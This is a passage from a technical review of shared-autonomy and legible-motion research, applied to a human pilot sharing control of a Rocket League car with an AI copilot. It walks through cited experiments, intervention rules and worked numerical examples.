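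Every participant worked with three kinds of motion. *Predictable* motion went directly to the cup, while *legible* motion exaggerated the direction. *Functional* motion came from an ordinary planner that only has to reach the goal without hitting anything, and it often twisted on the way. The important test was the third order, when the cups stood close together.

On that order, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference, because the direct reach was already clear. Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall, even though they had practiced with the predictable motion, which if anything should have made that motion feel more normal.

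The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people guessed the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, so an early clue is less useful if the person doesn't yet trust it enough to act on it.

The comparison with functional motion is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths. They also made every movement last the same time, so the robot had to move faster along the legible path, which was longer. A car already at top speed can't do that, so in Rocket League the same swing would also take longer.

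People also misjudged what they had expected. They rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the direct one, and some called it natural or efficient. But when 16 other people watched videos without needing to work out the goal, they picked the direct motion as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. People who find a partner easy to work with seem to conclude that it did what they expected. So when P1 and P2 called the software more predictable than the human in the Rocket League interviews, they may have meant that it was easier to play with. Researchers who want to know whether a pilot can predict a copilot have to ask for the prediction before the copilot acts.

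### Is a curved path the best signal?

People don't always exaggerate their movements to make their intentions clear. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. In half the reaches, an observer watched closely and the participants tried to show, through movement alone, which bottle they wanted. They slowed down, taking 750 ms on average instead of 650, and their hands opened to the widest point earlier in the reach. Many also changed how they gripped the bottle. Obvious detours were rare and mostly occurred when one bottle partly blocked the other.

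The researchers then put these cues into videos of a simulated robot arm and asked 30 people to guess its target as early as they could. The score was the fraction of the video a person had watched before guessing correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower is better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path only | 0.629 |
| Changed grip only | 0.515 |
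| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse, but not when the robot also changed its grip, and the combination with the best score included exaggeration. Kebüde and colleagues also cite an experiment in which straight motion conveyed intent better than curved motion, and a comparison by Bodden and colleagues in which no style was best overall.

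This doesn't refute the work on legible motion. Kebüde and colleagues based their exaggerated path on one participant's movements rather than calculating it from a legibility score, and people saw it from a single angle on a flat screen with little sense of depth. A bend that is obvious from above may hardly show from the front. The benefit of slower motion may also be partly an artifact of the scoring, because the half second someone might need to press a key is a smaller fraction of a longer video.

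But the study undermines the idea that a bigger detour is always clearer. Designers should test each of the copilot's signals from the pilot's viewpoint. Rocket League's camera usually follows the car from behind, so a sideways swing should be fairly easy to see, but a slight change of speed towards a distant ball may not be.

A robot can also learn to be legible without a formula for what people expect, so its designers don't have to guess the observer's cost function. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, thirty people did a joint task with a humanoid robot that learned by trial and error. The researchers rewarded the robot for the efficiency of the joint task, and legible behavior emerged because partners who understood the robot sooner could act sooner. This method is harder to use in a game because it depends on real partners, and a bot like Nexto needs far more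 practice than any group of people could provide.

### Observers who don't know what good play looks like

The formulas assume that the observer and the robot agree on what counts as efficient. This is a reasonable assumption when the robot is reaching across a table, but not when a beginner is watching expert Rocket League. Their ideas of efficiency can differ in two ways, which have different effects.

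The pilot may not have thought of the goal. If the copilot heads for the pad and swings as clearly as it did for the ball in the example, a pilot who thought both goals equally likely would give the pad a probability of 0.73. A beginner who had given the pad only a 5% chance would raise that to about 0.13, and would still be fairly sure the car was going for the ball. If the beginner doesn't know that pads exist, P(G) is zero and no swing can raise it. P12, whose copilot turned away from the ball to refuel, may have been in this position.

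The pilot may instead know the goal but not the technique. Nexto flips the car to gain speed, which lowers its cost of reaching a goal, but to a beginner the flip looks like wasted effort. Suppose the beginner adds one unit of cost for each flip, whether the car is going to the ball or the pad. The extra cost cancels out when the beginner compares the two goals, so the flip doesn't change their guess about the goal, but it lowers the predictability score by almost two thirds.

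Repeated flips do more damage once "something else" is a possible explanation. On the direct path in the example, the pilot initially gives it a probability of about 3%, which rises to 7% after one flip and 36% after three. The pilot is starting to doubt that the copilot has a sensible goal at all, rather than confusing one goal with another. P8 described something similar, though not in terms of probabilities, when she could find no logic in the software's jumps.

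To fix this, the copilot could avoid techniques the pilot doesn't know, or the pilot could learn them. Making the path more legible would not help. Dragan and Srinivasa consider both adapting the robot's cost function to each observer and training observers to expect the robot's way of moving. Their early results suggested that familiarity helped when the motion was already fairly natural but had severe limits when it wasn't. A flip may be easier to learn than the motion of an oddly jointed arm, because someone can explain the reason for it in one sentence.

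### From smooth paths to single presses

Unlike a path, which can bend by any amount, a jump either happens or doesn't. Researchers model such choices with a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made one step at a time. It lists the possible situations (*states*), the actions available in each, the probability of each action's possible outcomes, and the rewards.

*Guess what I'm doing* (2022), by Faria, Melo and Paiva, uses this framework to plan legible actions even when their results are uncertain. Each possible goal has its own set of rewards. As *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the method, the legibility of taking action a in state s, when the true goal is number n out of N equally likely goals, is

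P(goal n | s, a) = exp(β Q_n(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q_m(s, a)), summing over every goal m from 1 to N

Q_n(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then plays as well as possible for goal n. β controls how strongly the observer reacts to differences in value. The agent then looks for the policy that maximizes legibility over time.

Suppose the ball is hanging in the air above a charging pad, and a copilot playing for the ball has to decide whether to jump yet. With β = 1 and invented values, the choice might look like this:

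| Action | Value if the goal is the ball | Value if the goal is the pad | Probability of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.52 |
| Jump now | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.73 |
| Turn back | −10 | −12 | 0.88 |

Driving on is consistent with both goals. Jumping slightly too early, the discrete equivalent of swinging wide, carries a penalty of 0.2 for the copilot. But it strongly suggests that the copilot isn't aiming for the pad, because a car in the air would pass over it.

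In the last row, turning back is a terrible move for either goal, but it gets the highest legibility score because it is even worse for the pad. The formula compares goals and ignores how bad the action is, so a designer has to weigh legibility against playing well. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) balances the two by modifying policies that an agent has already learned, in a grid with goals at three corners. Under the original policies, the agent often headed for a wall next to its goal and followed it, even if that wall also led to another goal. The agent with legible policies chose a wall that led to only one goal.

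That agent scored its own legibility using the values it had learned for itself. This removes the need to model the observer, but it assumes that the observer understands the task as well as the agent does. If Nexto scored its jumps this way, it would choose actions that are clear to an observer who understands the game as well as Nexto does. The method also allows separate values for the observer, which a copilot for beginners would need.

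An agent can also find signals that work only for the modeled observer. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) considers observers who see only some of the squares in a grid. In one case, the best policy had the agent visit a visible square near its goal several times to strengthen the observer's belief before finishing its journey. A pilot who saw a car repeatedly move back and forth in front of a charging pad would probably think it was broken.

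Recent work has moved from single agents to teams. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) uses an apple-gathering game to contrast the most efficient sequence of actions with one that shows teammates which apple an agent is after. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) shows how existing planning software can produce plans that are somewhat less efficient but more legible, but leaves open whether people would judge the plans as its model does. That question matters a great deal for games, because the evidence from real observers comes mostly from moving arms and dots, and nobody has shown that a person finds a "legible" jump any clearer.

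### When the goal is already clear

In many of the confusing moments in Rocket League, the pilot knew perfectly well that the car was going for the ball. What they couldn't foresee was the next press. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) addresses this problem with a measure called *t-predictability*. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal, and has seen the first t actions, can correctly predict all of the remaining ones:

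P(a₍t+1₎, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t)

S is the starting state, G is the goal, and a₁ to a_T are the plan's actions in order. The planner looks for a plan whose first actions let an observer predict the rest. This differs from legibility, where the first actions reveal the goal, and from ordinary predictability, which requires the observer to predict the whole plan from the start.

A copilot might have two ways of turning the car around. One begins with a jump, after which the car could flip backward, flip sideways or come down. The other begins with the handbrake, which is almost always followed by a tight turn on the ground. With t = 1, the planner would choose the handbrake even if it took slightly longer. For P10, whose copilot jumped while he was reversing, this measure seems more useful than legibility, since there was little doubt about where the car was meant to go. But it still depends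 on what the pilot knows, because someone who has never seen a handbrake turn won't predict one.

### When the observer is also steering

In all of the experiments so far, the observer either watched a recording or worked beside the robot. A pilot is moving the same car, and wants to know whether the copilot has understood what *they* are trying to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* therefore changes what the motion has to reveal: the robot's belief about the user's goal, in place of a goal of its own. At each moment, the robot picks the action a with the highest value of

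λ × L(a) + Q(a)

L(a) measures the action's legibility. It is the log probability that a user with the inferred goal would take the action, minus the log probability that a user with the most easily confused goal would take it. Q(a) is higher when the action brings the robot closer to the inferred goal, and λ sets how much legibility counts. At λ = 0, the robot takes the shortest route. The robot considers only directions within a cone around that route, which limits exaggeration much as a trust region does.

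In a simple simulation, twenty people used the left stick of a game controller to move a dot towards one of two neighboring targets. The system paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot understood me" | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
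| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people named the target correctly only slightly more than half the time. The medium legibility setting eliminated almost all of these errors. The highest setting felt even more intuitive but did not improve the collaboration, and some people found it too pushy. Unlike someone watching from across a table, a person who is steering feels the exaggerated motion as interference with their own movement.

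In a second experiment, 15 people steered a real robot arm. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27%, apparently because they could tell sooner that the robot was going the right way and let it take over. The movement took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). That trade-off is worthwhile for someone picking up a box of tissues, but in Rocket League the delay gives an opponent time to act.

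The study did not specifically test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. If the robot usually inferred the right target, people could have earned their near-perfect scores on both questions just by assuming that it had. Legible motion should expose a mistake sooner, but it also pushes harder in the wrong direction.

The method suits some ways of dividing control of a shared car much better than others. A copilot that steers, as P12's and P13's did, could turn towards the charging pad early and visibly instead of swerving at the last moment. If both partners steer and the software averages their inputs, the copilot's turn is only half as strong, and the pilot may cancel the rest while trying to correct it. A copilot that has only the jump, boost and handbrake can't steer, so it can show its goal only through which button it presses and when, for example by saving its boosts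 for moments when only one goal would explain them.

The costs in the formulas would have to change too. V_G(Q), the lowest remaining cost from a point on the path, assumes that whoever planned the movement can also finish it. A half-flip has a low cost when Nexto drives alone, but a very high cost if the pilot controls the stick and has never turned a car in the air. The planner needs the lowest cost that the pilot and copilot can achieve together, which depends on how they divide the controls and on the pilot's skill.

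Researchers could measure both properties for button presses with fairly little effort, using recordings like those from the Rocket League study. For predictability, they would stop a clip just before the copilot acts, name its goal, and ask viewers which button it will press next, if any. For legibility, they would show the press without naming the goal and ask where the copilot is trying to go. Nexto doesn't output its goals, so researchers would first have to infer them from its later actions. Viewers have their hands free and didn't cause any of the motion, so they would probably do better than a pilot in the middle of a match. Researchers could measure the difference by pausing a few live matches and asking pilots the same questions.

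## How do assistance algorithms decide when to act?

A copilot has to decide whether to act before it can choose a legible action. Nexto acted whenever its policy called for it, regardless of what the pilot was pressing. In *shared autonomy*, a program infers or learns what the user is trying to do and adjusts or adds to the user's commands. Researchers in this field have proposed several rules for when the program should step in, most of which are meant to improve the result while leaving the user in control as much as possible. A copilot could do both and still surprise its pilot, because acting less often does not necessarily make it easier to anticipate.

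### Blending commands by confidence

One approach is to guess the user's goal from their movements and to help more as confidence in the guess grows. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes two versions. Some systems switch from the user to full automation once the probability of a goal passes a threshold. Others mix the user's command with the machine's, a method Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) called *policy blending*. The machine's weight, c, rises from 0 to 1 with its confidence, and the user's command gets the remaining weight, 1 − c. Collier and colleagues' robot arm also blended commands, but with a weight that stayed fixed during each movement.

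Suppose a pilot and a copilot both steer, and the car could be heading for either of two goals. Let c = 2P − 1, where P is the probability of the likelier goal, so that an even guess gives no help and certainty gives the copilot full control. The pilot holds the stick at +0.4 (right) and the copilot would steer −0.2 (left):

| Probability of the likelier goal | Copilot's weight, c | What the car receives |
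|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | +0.34 |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | +0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.14 |

The car has gone from turning right to turning left, although the pilot has not moved the stick. Based on Collier and colleagues' results, a pilot would probably notice the difference between the second and third rows, but nothing on the screen would explain it. The pilot may not mind if the copilot has guessed correctly, but is least able to correct a wrong guess when the copilot is most confident.

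### Planning when the goal is uncertain

Blending requires a best guess of the user's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an earlier alternative that plans for several goals at once. This method treats the task as a Markov decision process in which the user's goal is hidden. It requires a list of possible goals, a model of how the device responds to commands, and a model of how a user with each goal would tend to behave. It updates the probabilities of the goals after each new input from the user.

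Solving such a problem exactly usually takes too long, so Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell used a shortcut called *hindsight optimization* in 2015. It assumes that the machine will learn the goal right after its next action. The value of an action a is then just an average over the goals:

value of a = Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

P(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is how good the action is if g is the goal. With invented values for a copilot that has the ball to its left and a charging pad to its right, the choice looks like this:

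| Action | Value for the ball | Value for the pad | Average if P(ball) = 0.6 | Average if P(ball) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Drive straight | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Steer right | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

When the probability that the pilot is heading for the ball is 60%, the copilot drives straight, which is useful for both goals, while a blending copilot would already be pulling left. The copilot can therefore help before the pilot's goal is clear. Once the probability passes 75%, it turns left. The pilot can't see that probability, so the turn may come when nothing on the screen has changed.

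Driving straight is also the least legible choice, because it suits both goals equally well. Since the shortcut assumes the goal is about to become known, it assigns no value to testing the copilot's guess or revealing it to the pilot. The legible shared-autonomy method from 2026 adds a separate term for that value.

### Choosing the acceptable action closest to the pilot's

Reddy and colleagues wanted a copilot that could help without a list of goals. They trained one by reinforcement learning in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing. A main engine slows the fall, and side thrusters push the craft left or right. The copilot could not see the flags, so it had to learn to infer the landing site from the player's inputs.

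A copilot that always took the best action by its own estimate would make the pilot's keys useless. It would also spoil the pilot's inputs, because people steer by watching what their commands do. The copilot therefore discards any action that is much worse than the best one, then picks the remaining action closest to the pilot's. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

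Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions available, and α is the tolerance. At α = 0 only the best action is acceptable, and at α = 1 every action is, so the copilot never overrides the pilot.

Suppose the craft is falling too fast. The pilot presses left and leaves the main engine off. The game has six possible actions, and closeness is the number of settings, out of two, that match the pilot's:

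| Side thruster | Main engine | Value, Q | Q − Q_min | Settings that match the pilot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Left | On | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Right | On | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Left (pilot's choice) | Off | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| None | Off | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | Off | −4 | 0 | 1 |

With these invented values, the copilot's choice depends on the tolerance as follows:

| Tolerance, α | Lowest acceptable Q − Q_min | What the craft does |
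|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Main engine only; both of the pilot's settings overruled |
| 0.2 | 8 | Left thruster and main engine; steering kept |
| 0.5 | 5 | Left thruster and main engine; steering kept |
| 0.6 | 4 | Left thruster only; the pilot's command goes through |
| 1 | 0 | Left thruster only, as it would be for any command |

Loosening the tolerance gives the pilot back control of the steering first, then the engine. But at a tolerance of 0.6, the pilot's command barely qualifies. If the craft falls slightly faster and the command's value drops from 0 to −0.1, the engine fires, even though the pilot is pressing the same key and the situation looks the same.

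The cutoff also depends on the value of the worst action, even though nobody wants to take it. If firing the right thruster were worth −14 instead of −4, the pilot's command would score 14 out of 20 instead of 4 out of 10, and a tolerance of 0.3 would be enough to let it through. Making the worst action worse leads the copilot to allow a mistake it would otherwise have corrected, which no pilot could be expected to anticipate.

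Reddy and colleagues tested the rule on twelve people with an average age of 24. After 20 practice flights, each person flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, in varying order. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.6 and strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with help. Schaff and Walter report success rates of 30% to 80% for these participants. The pairs also reached the landing site more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too.

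The participants found that the copilot was good at preventing crashes but "somewhat inconsistent", and that it steadied the craft too readily, which slowed the descent. The hidden cutoff could explain the inconsistency, but the experiment didn't test this.

The design was easier to follow when the pilot pressed nothing, because the tolerance then fell to 0 and the copilot flew the craft by itself. A separate key let the pilot ask for no thrust. In a second study, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. Pressing any key gave the pilot full control, and letting go gave it to the copilot. The pilots typically turned the camera towards the object, then released the keys and let the copilot land. Four people are too few to show much, but under this rule pilots can tell who is flying by whether they are pressing a key.

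### Making the smallest correction

Reddy and colleagues' copilot needed feedback on whether each landing had succeeded. Schaff and Walter trained theirs only to fly safely, without telling it anything about the landing site. It adds a correction to the pilot's command, and its training minimizes

average size of the correction, subject to safety score ≥ d

where d is the lowest safety score the designers will accept. Without the first part, the copilot could prevent crashes by canceling everything the pilot did. For practice partners, the researchers trained programs to imitate nine novice players, mistakes included.

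Sixteen men with an average age of 26 then tried the copilot in Lunar Lander and in a version where they had to reach a floating target. They also flew with a placebo copilot that never changed their commands. They knew the copilots only as "copilot A" and "copilot B", practiced with each, and flew 20 test flights per copilot in each game. In Lunar Lander, they averaged a 90% success rate with the real copilot, and all of them did significantly better with it than with the placebo.

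They also rated the real copilot as more consistent (p = 0.006 in Lunar Lander and p = 0.03 in the other game), even though the placebo was perfectly consistent, since it did nothing every time. Schaff and Walter suggest that the participants didn't know how the spacecraft handled. If so, they may have blamed the placebo for drifts and spins they had caused themselves, much as some Rocket League players misjudged who had done what. They may also have been rating how reliably the flights went well. Either way, a high consistency rating doesn't show that people can predict what a copilot will do.

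In a harder game with a simulated drone, another 16 people rated the real copilot as more helpful, more trustworthy and better at collaborating. Schaff and Walter do not report an advantage in consistency in this game. Participants often said that the copilot overrode their commands to keep the drone level. They also ran out of time more often.

### Limiting the number of interventions

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, limited how often a copilot could overrule the pilot. With a *budget*, each step on which the copilot's action differs from the pilot's uses up one unit. When none are left, the pilot's commands always go through. With a *penalty*, the copilot can intervene as often as it likes, but each time costs it reward:

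reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the copilot overrules the pilot, otherwise 0)

A larger λ means fewer interventions. Because a good value is hard to guess, a third version adjusts λ during training to meet a target, such as overruling the pilot on 10% of steps.

Tan and colleagues tested all three with simulated pilots, some of which pressed keys at random or were slow to change them. The penalty worked best. In Super Mario Bros., it brought a pilot close to the best possible score while overruling the pilot on 21% of steps. The adjusting version tended to intervene often even with a low target, because it could still gain from intervening despite the penalty. A user who asked to lose control no more than 10% of the time might therefore lose it more often.

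The number of steps on which a copilot intervenes is a poor measure of what a person would notice. Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so a limit of 50 steps allows one second of intervention. The copilot could use that second for a single rescue or split it into 50 separate one-step interventions, and the count would be the same. A rescue that the pilot expected would also count the same as an equally long one that made no sense to them.

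The budget could even make a copilot harder to anticipate. The copilot might correct a mistake early in a flight and ignore the same mistake later because the budget had run out. An on-screen counter showing what remained of the budget would help, but it would give the pilot one more thing to watch. A limit on Nexto's jumps might likewise have made each remaining jump more surprising.

### Acting only when the action is better for every goal

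McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, argued that intervening is not bad in itself, so a copilot should pay only for unnecessary interventions. Their system, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), overrules the pilot only if its own action would be better whatever the pilot's goal is. It calculates

A = (goals for which the copilot's action is better − goals for which it is worse) ÷ all goals

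and acts only when A = 1. McMahan and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander had nine possible landing sites. If the copilot's action is better for eight of them and worse for one, A is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the pilot's command goes through. Firing the main engine just before a crash would pass the test. Steering left usually would not, because some of the sites are on the right.

Eight people with no experience of the game played it with a two-stick controller under three conditions: alone, with a copilot that adjusted all their commands to be more like an expert's, and with IDA, which used the same copilot but let it act only when A = 1. Each person flew 90 times under each condition without knowing which one it was.

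| Result of the flight | Alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the right site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The constant copilot prevented the most crashes, but it often kept people from landing where they wanted or from landing at all. With IDA, people crashed somewhat more often but succeeded much more often. McMahan and colleagues don't mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may have favored IDA, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 14% to 92%.

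On five-point scales, participants found landing easier with IDA than with the constant copilot, felt more in control, and believed their inputs had more effect on the craft. They rated that effect about as high as when they flew alone. The researchers did not ask them whether they could tell when IDA would step in.

Some pilots might learn to tell when IDA will intervene. It did so mostly at the start of a flight, when the game gave the craft a random push, and again at touchdown. A person could also remember the rule "It helps when I'm about to do something bad for any landing", unlike a cutoff at 40% of the range of values. But pilots need to know which actions are bad to use this rule, so a novice who doesn't realize that the craft is about to tip over will still be surprised when the copilot levels it.

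McMahan and colleagues proved that IDA doesn't harm a nearly perfect pilot, and that with a very poor one it does at least as well as the copilot alone. For pilots in between, the guarantee is weaker and allows a loss that can grow with the number of interventions and with how much pilot and copilot disagree. This possible loss deserves attention partly because IDA judges each action by what would happen if an expert took over afterward. The jump that interrupted P10 could score well on that basis, even though P10 couldn't complete the turn.

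### Inferring what a driver wants to do

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) studies car racing, which has opponents, unlike Lunar Lander. Lunar Lander pilots all share one goal, but two good racing drivers in the same position may want opposite things. The assistant infers whether the driver means to overtake or stay behind, or which side of the opponent the driver prefers, and adds its own steering and throttle to the driver's. Training rewards the assistant for helping the driver achieve the inferred goal and penalizes large inputs from the assistant.

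The researchers tested it only with simulated drivers, most of them imperfect. On a stretch with sharp bends, drivers with each of the four aims got further on average with help. On a straight, the results were mixed. DeCastro and colleagues warn that the wrong kind of help makes the driver and assistant fight for control of the car and will probably end in a collision or a spin.

This kind of assistant might have helped P12, because it could have inferred from her boost towards the ball that she wanted to hit it. But an assistant that can infer what the driver wants can't necessarily infer what the driver thinks the assistant is about to do.

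### Estimating what the person assumes about the machine

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, September 2026) comes closer to that. Its method starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and limited reasoning. The researchers build a series of five simulated humans, the first of whom acts as if the robot were not there. They compute the robot's best response to that human, then the best response of a second human who expects that robot, and so on up to the fifth human.

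While the person and robot work together, the robot compares the actual movement with what each of the five humans would have produced. The probability of type j is

P(j) = exp(−β R_j) ÷ Σ exp(−β R_k), summing over all five types k

R_j is the total prediction error for that type so far, and β sets how quickly errors count against that type. In a shared car, a pilot who never expects the copilot to boost would steer into every turn the same way, while one who expects a boost would turn a little earlier. The copilot could infer from the car's path which kind of pilot it has.

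The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which combines distance from the target with both partners' effort. The method therefore accounts for the person's assumptions but doesn't try to fulfill them. The robot will take a surprising action if doing so lowers the expected cost, and it avoids surprises only to the extent that they lead the person to act in ways that raise that cost.

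In one simulation, this approach cut the cost by 40.1% compared with responding only to the most likely type, and by 27.5% compared with averaging the stored responses to all five types. The robot's effort fell sharply, but the simulated human's effort was the highest of the three approaches, at 67.6 compared with 64.9 and 62.5 for the other two. This is a drawback for someone who uses a copilot because of muscle weakness, though designers could give human effort more weight in the cost function.

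The method hasn't yet been tested with real people, who may not resemble any of the five types. It also assumes that the goal is known and never changes. Even with simulated humans, it could be slow to recognize the types. After a full minute in a robot-arm simulation, it gave 36% probability to a type whose true share was 83%.

### Help changes what people do

All of these methods change the pilot's game, and the pilot may respond by playing differently. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, showed how large that response can be. They recruited 240 people online and paired them to drive cars remotely in opposite directions along the same single-lane road. Half of the pairs drove palm-sized robot cars on a model landscape, and half drove virtual cars.

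Each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round, and the amount shrank with time. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%, but if the cars crashed, neither driver reached the goal or earned anything. The best arrangement over ten rounds was to take turns giving way. In half of the pairs, both cars also had an assistant that swerved automatically if the cars' centers came within about 21 centimeters of each other.

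Without the assistant, the cars crashed in 11% to 23% of rounds, depending on the setting and on whether drivers could send each other short messages. Drivers took turns in 5% to 25% of rounds. With the assistant, crashes dropped sharply and turn-taking disappeared completely. Drivers also sent fewer messages and waited longer to swerve:

| Drivers who had swerved | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
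|---|---|---|
| Before the collision warning, at about 35 cm | 37.9% | 6.6% |
| Before the assistant's trigger distance, at about 21 cm | 61.3% | 23.5% |

Shirado and colleagues also classified 66.6% of driving as purely self-interested with the assistant, up from 19.4% without it. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which didn't count drivers as making way when the assistant swerved for them. This problem doesn't affect the delay in swerving, because the delay happened before the assistant could act.

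This assistant was about as predictable as an assistant can be, because it did one thing at a fixed distance and a tutorial explained it beforehand. That predictability probably let drivers rely on it. They no longer needed to work out what the other person would do, so they stopped developing the habits that had let some pairs cooperate.

The experiment suggests that a pilot who learns that the copilot always brakes in time may stop braking. But it studied people in separate cars with partly opposed interests, so it doesn't show that a pilot would stop cooperating with a copilot. If the pilot did stop braking, a copilot trained on their earlier driving would have an outdated model of them. Schaff and Walter acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which needs a model of the human during training even though people adapt to the assistant.

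### When there is no jump command to stay close to

Most of these rules compare the copilot's action with a command from the pilot. That works for P3, who shared the steering with the copilot, but most of the Rocket League players shared no controls with it. P10, for example, did not control jumping, so the copilot had no jump command to match, correct or overrule.

The closest-acceptable-action rule could handle the missing command in two ways. If the copilot treats it as a sign that the pilot has let go of the keys, the tolerance falls to 0 and the copilot takes whichever action it rates highest, as Nexto already did. If the copilot instead treats it as "don't jump", it will jump only when staying on the ground is unacceptable. The smallest-correction rule and IDA would also jump less often if they treated the missing command as "don't jump".

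This might have prevented some of the jumps that Nexto made just to gain a little speed. But the pilot gave the copilot the job of jumping, and a copilot that jumps only in emergencies leaves much of that job undone. The copilot also can't make a small correction to a button that is either pressed or not.

The pilot's steering and acceleration can still help the copilot infer the goal, even when the copilot can't control them. The method of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues fits this arrangement best because it gives the partners separate inputs from the start. In their robot-arm simulation, the human pushes the end of the arm while the robot turns the joints.

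If there is no command to stay close to, a copilot could stay close to what the pilot expects. A simple rule would be to choose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + μ × log P(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the pilot gives to the copilot's taking action a next, and μ sets how much surprise matters. Suppose μ = 0.5 and the pilot thinks there is a 5% chance of a jump:

| Situation | Score for jumping | Score for staying down | Choice |
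|---|---|---|---|
| A flip for a little extra speed | 5.0 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 4.5 − 0.03 = 4.47 | Stay down |
| A jump to save a goal | 9.0 − 1.5 = 7.5 | 4.5 − 0.03 = 4.47 | Jump |

The copilot would give up a small gain to avoid surprising the pilot but would still make the save. As the pilot came to expect flips, the penalty would shrink and the copilot could use them more often. The difficult part is estimating P(a), which designers would have to do from pilots' own predictions. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule.

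## Does a stronger partner make a better partner?

A copilot that stays close to what the pilot expects will sometimes pass up a stronger move. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the copilot's skill helps the person sharing the controls. Nexto plays far better than its pilots did, but it never learned to share control of a car with a pilot.

### Habits that only one team knows

Developers often train game-playing programs by *self-play*, in which an agent practices with or against copies of itself. This can produce superhuman players in competitive games, but in cooperative games it can also produce habits that only the agent's own copies can interpret.

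Suppose a ball is dropping in front of a shared car. One partner steers while the other controls the direction of the jump, and they have to choose a side at the same moment without talking. They score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Two teams train separately. Team A happens to settle on left and Team B on right:

| Who steers | Who jumps | Choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
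| Team A | Team A | Left, left | 1 |
| Team B | Team B | Right, right | 1 |
| Team A | Team B | Left, right | 0 |
| Team B | Team A | Right, left | 0 |

Both teams play perfectly, so neither has any reason to change, and more practice would not help a mixed pair. A person who joined Team A would have to guess. They would soon learn this one habit, but a complicated game can have many.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) calls such habits *conventions*, following the philosopher David Lewis. A convention is a shared habit that determines which of several workable options everyone uses, such as driving on the right. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training, without a chance to agree on conventions first.

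*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9, and they can coordinate on it without prior agreement because it is the only lever with a different reward.

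Their training method, Other-Play, finds the tenth lever by changing what the agent tries to maximize:

self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies, and φ is a random relabeling of equivalent options, such as swapping left and right. Because its partner's labels might be swapped, an agent gains nothing from a private preference for left.

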